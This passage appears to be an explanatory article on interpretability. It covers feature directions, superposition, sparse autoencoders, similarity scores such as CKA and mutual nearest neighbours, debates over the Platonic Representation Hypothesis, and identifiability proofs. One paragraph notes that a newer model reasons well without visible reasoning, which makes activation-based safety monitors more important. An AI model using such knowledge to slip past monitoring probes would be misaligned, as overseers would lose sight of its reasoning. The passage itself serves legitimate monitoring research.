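# Matching and transferring learned features between the embedding spaces of different models

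## What is a feature, and why do two models write it in different coordinates?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and transforms that vector layer by layer to produce an output. Each layer's vectors lie in an embedding space, also called a representation space, where each input is a point and the numbers in its vector are the point's coordinates. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, describe these spaces in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Most of their work describes one model at a time. Whether a description also holds for a second, separately trained model depends on whether the two models learned the same features and whether researchers can match each feature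 in one to its counterpart in the other.

### Two embedding spaces

A text embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Search systems use these vectors to find documents that match a query in meaning even when they share no words with it. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the abstracts of more than 420,000 astronomy and computer science papers through OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers, or coordinates, for each text. The model spreads each property of a text, such as being about black holes, over many coordinates, and each coordinate contributes to many properties.

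The second example is the residual stream of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The residual stream is this running total. This description comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the stream as a pure communication channel, since the layers do all the processing and the stream only accumulates what they add. A transformer has one such space at every layer, so anyone comparing two transformers must first pick a layer in each.

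### Features as directions

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that measures how strongly a property is present. They proposed that features correspond to directions in a layer's space. Some directions lie along a single neuron, which is one unit of the layer and so one coordinate of its vector, while others combine several neurons. Their best-studied case was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and they gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. When they optimised an image to make such a neuron fire, curves appeared in it. When they rotated a picture that activated one detector, its response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got much the same behaviour.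 This is a demanding standard of proof, and the evidence covers only one family of features in one model.

The general form of the idea is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it as a sum. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, then the vector is

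x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". Only the step from feature strengths to vector is linear. The computation that determines whether a text is sarcastic, for example, can be arbitrarily complicated.

Two common tools rely on this sum. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a vector by measuring how far the vector points in a given direction. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Both often work well. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) take this as significant evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis, that many features are directions. They think the strong version, that every feature is a direction, is unlikely.

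Hewitt (2026) challenges the linear view of features in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on the strength at which it is added. This should not happen if strength only measures how much of a feature is present. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated one. One could object that these vectors are artificial because gradient descent searched for them. Hewitt answers that vectors from other methods have no better claim to be natural, and that optimised vectors steer better. The experiments show that a network can respond to a direction in a very non-linear way, but not how often this happens with the directions it uses on ordinary inputs. Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear. Two directions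 that line up between models may therefore still have different effects when used for steering.

### More features than dimensions

Olah and colleagues found that a single neuron often responds to more than one feature, so we can't describe a model simply by going through its neurons one at a time. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic and suspected a cause they named superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

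Elhage and colleagues showed that a very small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses five feature values x into two numbers, h = Wx, and is trained to recover the original values as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are usually nonzero, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is usually zero, it can keep all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

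To see why this works, suppose one feature is active with strength 1 and all directions have length 1. The two neighbouring directions are 72 degrees away, so measuring along them gives a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31. The two far directions are 144 degrees away and give about −0.81. ReLU turns the −0.81 into zero, and a bias b of about −0.31 cancels the other false readings, though it also lowers the active feature's reading by the same amount. When several features are active at once, the false readings add up, so this method needs features that are rarely active. Larger spaces can hold far more features this way, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

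Researchers again disagree about how much of this happens in real networks. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the earlier paper misinterpreted its evidence. He says the car feature that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons was not hidden, since no later neuron reads that combination back out. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as one job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports results in favour of neurons. Others are not persuaded. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from polysemantic neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part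 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This makes an explanation in terms of neurons longer, but it gives little evidence about whether any one neuron is clear.

All these neurons are in the transformer's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that applies a non-linear function to a wide row of hidden units. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, the encouraging findings about neurons do not carry over to the residual stream, where researchers still need another way to find the feature directions.

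### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two lines:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's activation vector, with d numbers, and z is a much longer list of F numbers, one for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and multiplying it by h measures how far h points that way. The bias b_enc shifts the threshold, and the function σ sets negative or small values to zero, so only a few latents are active on any one input. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds when it is active, scaled by its entry in z. The output ĥ is therefore a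 weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant b_dec, which is the form the linear representation hypothesis proposes for activations. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty for having too many active latents.

A latent has two directions: the encoder's, which detects the feature, and the decoder's, which writes it. The two can differ because the encoder has to distinguish the feature from its neighbours, while the decoder has to reconstruct the vector.

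One of the SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on their paper abstracts has 9,216 latents for the 1,536 dimensions, and 64 of them are active on each abstract. To find out what each latent stands for, they had a language model write a label based on some abstracts that activate the latent and some that do not. A second model then used the label to predict which other abstracts would activate the latent. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. Researchers have to repeat this procedure for every latent in each new dictionary, which is the full set of latents that an SAE has learned.

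The standard score for a reconstruction is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation vector and both sums run over the same inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below zero. At 0.9, the squared error is a tenth of what the average alone would give. The same formula can score an attempt to predict one model's vectors from another's.

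Even when an SAE explains most of the variance in a model's activations, its latents may not be the units the model itself uses. Gerasimov and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn substantially different latents. So when a latent has no match in a second model, the cause may be the SAE rather than a difference between the models.

### No common axes

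Suppose now that two models do have the same features. Their vectors can still look completely different. Take two models with two-dimensional embedding spaces, each of which represents two properties of a text:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| About animals | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| In French | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| About animals and in French | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Model B's space is Model A's rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. The next layer of Model A uses the first coordinate to determine whether a text is about animals, and the next layer of Model B uses the second. The result is the same, and the two models behave identically on every input. But comparing raw directions would match the wrong features. Model A's "French" direction is the same as Model B's "animals" direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, while the two "animals" directions are at right angles, with a similarity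 of 0.

Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to it by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The model computes the same outputs as before, but its embeddings have different coordinates. Training depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't favour one version over the other. Which version a training run produces depends on factors such as its random starting weights.

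Some layers do have special axes. An MLP block applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, so a rotation would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Even there, the order of the units is arbitrary, so the seventh neuron of one model has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of another. The residual stream should have no privileged basis in theory, but in practice its axes are slightly special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Knowing that some axes matter within a model doesn't give us a way to pair them with another model's axes. If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, we can't compute a cosine between their raw vectors either.

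One way around the problem is to compare only properties that a rotation doesn't change, such as the angles and distances between inputs within each model. Another is to fit a map from one space to the other and then compare directions. In the table, a quarter turn is enough. For real models, the simplest choice is a Procrustes rotation, which is the rotation (reflections allowed) that brings one model's vectors closest to the other's on the same inputs.

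### What "the same feature" can mean

In the two-dimensional example, the two models' "animals" features are the same in every respect, but in real models, two features can match in some of the three respects that matter and differ in others.

One way two features can match is by being active on the same inputs. This is the easiest kind of match to check, since it needs only a set of texts or images and no map between the spaces. But different features can also match this way by accident. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. If nearly every furry thing in the test images is a dog, those images won't be enough to tell the two detectors apart.

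Two features can also match by direction, meaning that their directions coincide after a map carries one space onto the other. The result then depends on the map, including how much freedom it has and which inputs were used to fit it.

The last is effect, meaning that adding or removing the feature changes the output of both models in the same way. To test this, the researcher has to intervene in the models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same simple effect in both cases: it pushes the model towards the word "John", as the tool is called John the Ripper. Matching features by activity and matching them by effect could therefore give this neuron different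 partners in another model, and both matches would be valid.

### The universality claim

The question of whether models share features is older than *Zoom In*, but its usual form comes from the third of that essay's "speculative claims": "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.) Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such low-level features were the rule or the exception. They wanted a demonstration, over many models, that the same features recur and not just correlated ones.

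They also argued that if universality holds in a strong form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some findings would carry over between models and the rest would need fresh work.

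Models keep changing, and the tools that depend on their internals now include safety monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. A probe trained for that purpose is a direction in one model's activation space. For each new model, researchers have to transfer that direction or retrain the probe. They also have to transfer or redo the labels on thousands of SAE latents.

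## How similar are the embedding spaces of different models?

One way to compare two models is to look at how each arranges the same inputs, rather than at individual features. If both models put a text about wolves close to one about dogs and far from one about tax law, they arrange those three texts similarly, even if their coordinates differ. Researchers have developed many scores based on this idea. Those debating whether models grow more alike as they improve mostly use two of them, CKA and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score.

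### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. Run n inputs through both models. Put the first model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the second model's in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's average. Then take the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model. This gives two tables of similarities, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, both with n rows and n columns even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. CKA compares the tables entry by entry:

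CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional to each other and 0 when they have nothing in common. A rotation leaves every dot product as it was, so the two models in the earlier table, whose spaces differ by a quarter turn, have a CKA of 1.

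The same number has a second form:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of coordinates, one from each model, and the entry measures how far the two vary together. So comparing all pairs of inputs comes to the same thing as comparing all pairs of coordinates, and the directions with the most variance count the most.

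CKA does change when one space is stretched along some directions. The next layer's weights can undo such a stretch, so two models that compute exactly the same function can have a CKA below 1. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as inputs (provided that its vectors are linearly independent), so it can't be used to separate good matches from bad ones. They also argued that stretching is meaningful, because gradient descent learns faster along directions of high variance, and networks with different starting weights end up with similar high-variance directions. In their tests, CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, where earlier scores failed. They also used it to find that networks trained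 on different image datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

### The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score

The second score ignores distances and looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in Model A, N_A(i), and in Model B, N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

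This example uses invented numbers to compare a captioned photograph of a fire engine, the query, with six other captioned photographs. A vision model embeds the photographs, and a language model embeds the captions. The table gives each item's similarity to the query.

| Item | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Ambulance | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Police car | 0.69 | 0.63 |
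| Tractor | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Fire station | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Sunset | 0.35 | 0.12 |

With k = 3, the query's nearest neighbours in the vision model are the bus, the ambulance and the police car. In the language model, they are the fire station, the ambulance and the police car. The models share two of the three neighbours, so this query scores 2/3. The full score is the average over all items, each used once as the query. If the fire station's similarity in the language model rose from 0.77 to 0.99, the score would stay the same, because it depends only on which items are the three nearest.

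A score of 0.67 is only 0.17 above the null baseline of 0.5, because two random sets of three out of six items share 1.5 items on average.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and texts are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the reality behind them. They also proved that, in an idealised world, certain models trained on different views of the same events learn the same similarities between those events.

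Their main test compared vision models with language models, most of which had never been trained together. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models, treating each picture and its caption as one item. For each pair of models, they computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 for every combination of layers and kept the highest. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images together with captions.

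The better a language model predicted web text, the more closely its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP matched them best, as expected, because it was trained to match images with text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more similar to each other than weak models were.

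The highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. Still, on average the two spaces shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences. We can infer little from the score about whether individual features match, because a few broad features, such as whether an item shows a person, a building or a map, could produce this much overlap.

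The choice of score also mattered. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred to compare neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That is reasonable for a search engine, but it leaves a gap between claim and evidence, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In the idealised version of the hypothesis, models agree on all distances. This would guarantee agreement on neighbours, which is a much weaker condition.

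### Scores for unrelated spaces

Bigger models are usually wider (more dimensions) and deeper (more layers). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that greater width and depth can both raise similarity scores even when two models have nothing in common.

Width matters most for CKA. Take two unrelated models whose d coordinates are all independent random numbers with variance 1. The true covariance between any coordinate of the first and any coordinate of the second is zero, but the covariance measured on n inputs is slightly off, with an expected square of 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds these squares over all d × d pairs of coordinates, and because squares can't cancel, the errors accumulate to d²/(n − 1). The denominator is about d, so CKA is about d/n instead of zero. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. The formula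 only holds while d is much smaller than n, but the error in CKA keeps growing beyond that point. In a very wide space, random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated spaces have nearly the same table of similarities and CKA approaches 1. For the models that Huh and colleagues tested, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

The neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If the two spaces are unrelated, each set of k neighbours is a random draw from the other n − 1 items, and the expected score is k/(n − 1). This baseline doesn't depend on the width of the model, and researchers can keep it the same for every pair of models by fixing k and n.

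Depth affects both scores. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance results is higher on average than the best of 100. This raises the scores of deeper models, though the effect grows slowly with the number of pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibration. They shuffle the pairing, so that each caption goes with a random picture, and recompute the score. Shuffling breaks any real correspondence but leaves the width, depth and number of inputs as they were. If the original analysis kept the best pair of layers, so must the shuffled one, with the same shuffle for all layers. After a few hundred shuffles, they take the score τ that only about 5% of results exceed, and rescale the real score s:

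s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, if s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Perfect agreement still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

They then repeated the test of Huh and colleagues on 204 pairs of a vision and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA with its own correction for chance, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, but for the neighbour score it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. A variant of CKA that responds only to very close points and depends on their exact distances showed no significant agreement for most pairs after calibration. They concluded that models converge on which points are near each other, but not on how near they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation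 Hypothesis.

All 204 pairs stayed above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the spaces do have some global similarity. The increase in that similarity with model capability largely disappeared after calibration, but Shi and colleagues argue that calibration itself can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from whichever pair of layers scores highest by chance, which may not be the pair on which the models agree most, and it rises with the number of dimensions that a model effectively uses. In the first LLaMA family, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of each model alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question, and a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero.

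A high raw CKA value for two wide models on a thousand inputs may come from their width alone. Anyone who wants to match features can check this with a shuffled control, which takes a few seconds to run.

### Neighbours in a larger collection

The neighbour score can also be misleading in small collections, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed by searching for neighbours in much larger ones. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest picture to a given car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree simply because there is nothing closer to choose. Among millions of items, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both neighbours are good.

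When the gallery (the set of items to search) grew from 1,024 to 15 million items and the 1,024 queries stayed the same, agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Agreement also fell when the best layers were chosen afresh for each gallery size, when detailed descriptions of about 500 words replaced the Wikipedia captions, and when several other pairs of models were tested.

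The score could fall simply because the task gets harder, so they ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. With k = 1, the score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B as the gallery grew to a million items, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The models in each of these pairs are closely related, but the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, also held up far better than the score for any pair of a vision and a language model. The collapse is therefore specific to comparisons between images and text. This matters for feature matching because most attempts involve two language models or two vision models.

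When k grows with the gallery, so that the neighbours are always the nearest 1%, agreement between images and text stays stable at every size. Koepke and colleagues base their objection to Gröger and colleagues' "local" reading on this result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the gallery, which is enough to capture a broad category such as vehicles but not much more. Koepke and colleagues think the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap. Truly local agreement would have to persist when k is far below 1% of the gallery, and the agreement between images and text does not persist there.

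Shi and colleagues add that at least part of the collapse is due to scale. With k fixed, a larger gallery shrinks each neighbourhood, so the test compares the spaces at ever shorter distances. They conjecture that the score can level off between 0 and 1 even for two smooth and closely related spaces, and that it falls to zero only if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. A score of 0.008 could be approaching either zero or a small positive limit. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) concludes that scores with different values of k and n are hard to compare directly. A score such as 0.135 or 0.008 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both values.

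Koepke and colleagues also tested whether agreement has kept rising with model strength. They fitted a line to the 19 language models from the earlier work and used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer models with DINOv2. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement had levelled off, and the line's explained variance was negative, from −0.58 to −1.75. When they used two tests closer to plain text prediction, the explained variance was 0.30 and 0.49, but it also turned negative when they scored base models and models with further training separately. They compared the language models only with DINOv2, so agreement might be higher with a stronger vision model, although all four sizes of DINOv2 they tried gave similar results.

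To find out what images and text share, they used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with a long caption for each picture. They ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the two rankings. Then they reduced each space to its few directions of greatest variance and measured how the correlation changed as they added more. It peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Each model ordered items consistently along the extra directions, so these were not noise, but the two models' orders differed. Most of the agreement between images and text therefore comes from a few broad distinctions.

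One of their results fits the contrast between coarse and fine structure less well. Across the whole collection, the correlation between vision and language models was 51–58% of the correlation between two vision models. Within single classes, where only fine differences remain, it was 77–85%. So vision and language models share some fine structure, even if they rarely agree on an item's closest neighbours.

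### Relations and distances

CKA covers the whole space and uses numerical similarities, while the neighbour score covers small regions and uses only the identity of the neighbours. When one trend survives calibration and the other doesn't, either difference could be the cause. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate the effects of these two differences.

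Another score covers the whole space but ignores distances. It compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n points with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees. Like the neighbour score, it stayed above chance after calibration for all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

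Next they made both scores sensitive to distance. Each shared neighbour or link now counts with a weight

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models after each space has been put on a common scale, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

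A smaller τ penalises the same mismatch more heavily, so the scores had to fall. The rise with model size also flattened for both scores, which is more informative. You et al. concluded that the contrast between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global.

The part about distances is well supported and agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found, but the part about global relations is weaker. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. On the vision and language pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The tree score is therefore mostly a neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain why the tree and neighbour scores are so highly correlated. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but these showed no established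 trend with model size.

Differences in the distances between inputs don't necessarily prevent feature matching. If two models represent the same properties at different strengths, these distances will differ even though every feature has a counterpart.

### From whole spaces to single features

A small calculation shows how far the scores for whole spaces can depart from the share of features that two models have in common. Suppose that two models both represent whether a text is in French and whether it is about animals, that the two properties are independent, and that each has its own perpendicular direction. In Model A, the French direction has a variance of 10 and the animal direction a variance of 1. In Model B it is the other way round. The second form of the CKA formula then gives

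CKA = (10 × 1 + 1 × 10) / (√(10² + 1²) · √(1² + 10²)) = 20/101 ≈ 0.20

The models share all their features, yet their similarity score is only 0.20. A text's nearest neighbours would also differ between the models, since Model A groups texts mainly by language and Model B mainly by topic.

Now suppose that both models represent French with a variance of 10, and each also has one feature, with a variance of 1, that the other lacks. This time CKA is 10²/101, or about 0.99, although half of each model's features have no counterpart. Real spaces may be closer to this second case. In the ImageNet test of Koepke and colleagues, the three directions of greatest variance carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Most latents of a sparse autoencoder contribute little variance, so two models could differ in many of them without much effect on the score.

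A simple remedy for the first case is to fit a linear map that can stretch each direction by a different amount. A Procrustes rotation can't do this, because it preserves all distances. But the extra freedom also makes it easier to find matches where there are none. With at least as many dimensions as inputs, a linear map can fit almost anything, which is why Kornblith and colleagues rejected scores that such maps leave unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar argument about convergence in general. If any linear map is allowed, convergence on a finite sample can become nearly trivial, and if only rotations are allowed, models with different widths and objectives will generally fail the test. Anyone who claims that two spaces match therefore has to state which maps are allowed and which inputs the claim covers.

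All of these scores also leave out the models' outputs, so they can't show whether a shared direction has the same effect in both models. The best reason to expect that features can be matched comes from comparisons within one kind of input. When Koepke and colleagues gave the same ImageNet captions to six language models from different families, the rankings of distances within each class were almost identical across models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models evidently share a lot of fine structure, but a correlation over whole captions can't identify the features that produce it.

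## Why would separately trained models arrive at the same representation?

Different language models arrange the same captions in almost the same way, although their training never compares one model's embeddings with another's. This may be because they learn the same task. If two models make the same predictions, they may have to represent their inputs in similar ways. Identifiability is the question of how far a model's behaviour determines its internal representation.

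### Equal predictions

By its last layer, a language model has turned the text so far, x, into a final embedding f(x) with d numbers. It also stores a vector g(y), again with d numbers, for every token y in its vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers end in the same way, with classes in place of tokens.

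These probabilities can't fix f completely, because the change of coordinates that Elhage and colleagues described works here too. Replace f(x) by Mf(x) and g(y) by M⁻ᵀg(y), where M is any invertible matrix and M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and every score stays the same:

(Mf)·(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = f·g

For example, if f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3), the score is 5. If M adds the second coordinate to the first, f becomes (3, 1). M⁻ᵀ then subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so g becomes (1, 2) and the score is still 5.

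Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models have the same embedding dimension d and the same output probabilities for every input, then a single invertible matrix A maps one model's embeddings to the other's: f′(x) = Af(x) for all x. This result is called linear identifiability.

The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and compare the probability of some other token y with that of y₀. The sum in the formula cancels, which leaves

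log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Each token y therefore gives one linear equation that connects f(x) with f′(x). Now take d such tokens and put their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) in the columns of a matrix G, and those of the second model in G′. Together the equations become

G′ᵀf′(x) = Gᵀf(x), and so f′(x) = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀf(x)

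The matrix (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ is the A of the theorem. It doesn't depend on x, so the same map works for every input.

The last step works only if G and G′ are invertible, which is called the diversity condition. The model needs at least d + 1 outputs, and their difference vectors must point in d independent directions. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so it has far more outputs than it needs. A classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions fails the condition because ten classes give at most nine independent differences.

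The theorem holds regardless of how the two models compute f, so they can have different architectures and numbers of layers. But it applies only to the final embedding, just before the scores, and not to the residual stream at earlier layers, where researchers find many of the features they study.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how close real models come to this ideal. They used the mean canonical correlation, which pairs directions in the two spaces so that the inputs' positions along them correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. It is 1 if an invertible linear map turns one space into the other. In a toy task with 18 classes and two dimensions, two networks with different starting weights scored close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps. For encoders of image patches, the score rose with longer training, more data and more hidden units. They then compared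 four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, keeping only each model's directions of greatest variance. The final embeddings were much more strongly correlated than those at three earlier layers. This fits the theory, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the four models differ in dimension and in how well they predict text.

### Unequal dimensions and unused directions

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, removed both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have the same number of dimensions. They start from the observation that part of an embedding may have no effect on the predictions. For instance, if all the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) lie in a plane, moving f(x) at right angles to that plane changes no prediction. They call the number of dimensions that affect the predictions the model's effective complexity.

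They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and an invertible linear map relates the effective parts of their spaces. A model with 4,096 dimensions can therefore be equivalent to one with 768 if it uses no more than 768 of its dimensions for prediction. Outside the effective parts, the spaces can differ in any way, including through non-linear distortions that vary from model to model. The ten-class classifier has at most nine effective dimensions, and its predictions do not constrain the other 503.

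This also determines which linear properties equivalent models must share. Suppose a linear probe on a text's embedding predicts how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. If the directions involved lie in the effective part, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do. Similarly, the difference between the embeddings of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model, but in an equivalent model these differences only have to be parallel within the effective part.

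In practice, researchers see such parallels in plots of the whole space. The theorem permits large distortions outside the effective part, but these would hide the parallels, so real models apparently don't have such distortions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some equivalent solutions over others. Their results also assume that both models have the same vocabulary, which is often false for models from different developers.

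### Predictions that are close but not equal

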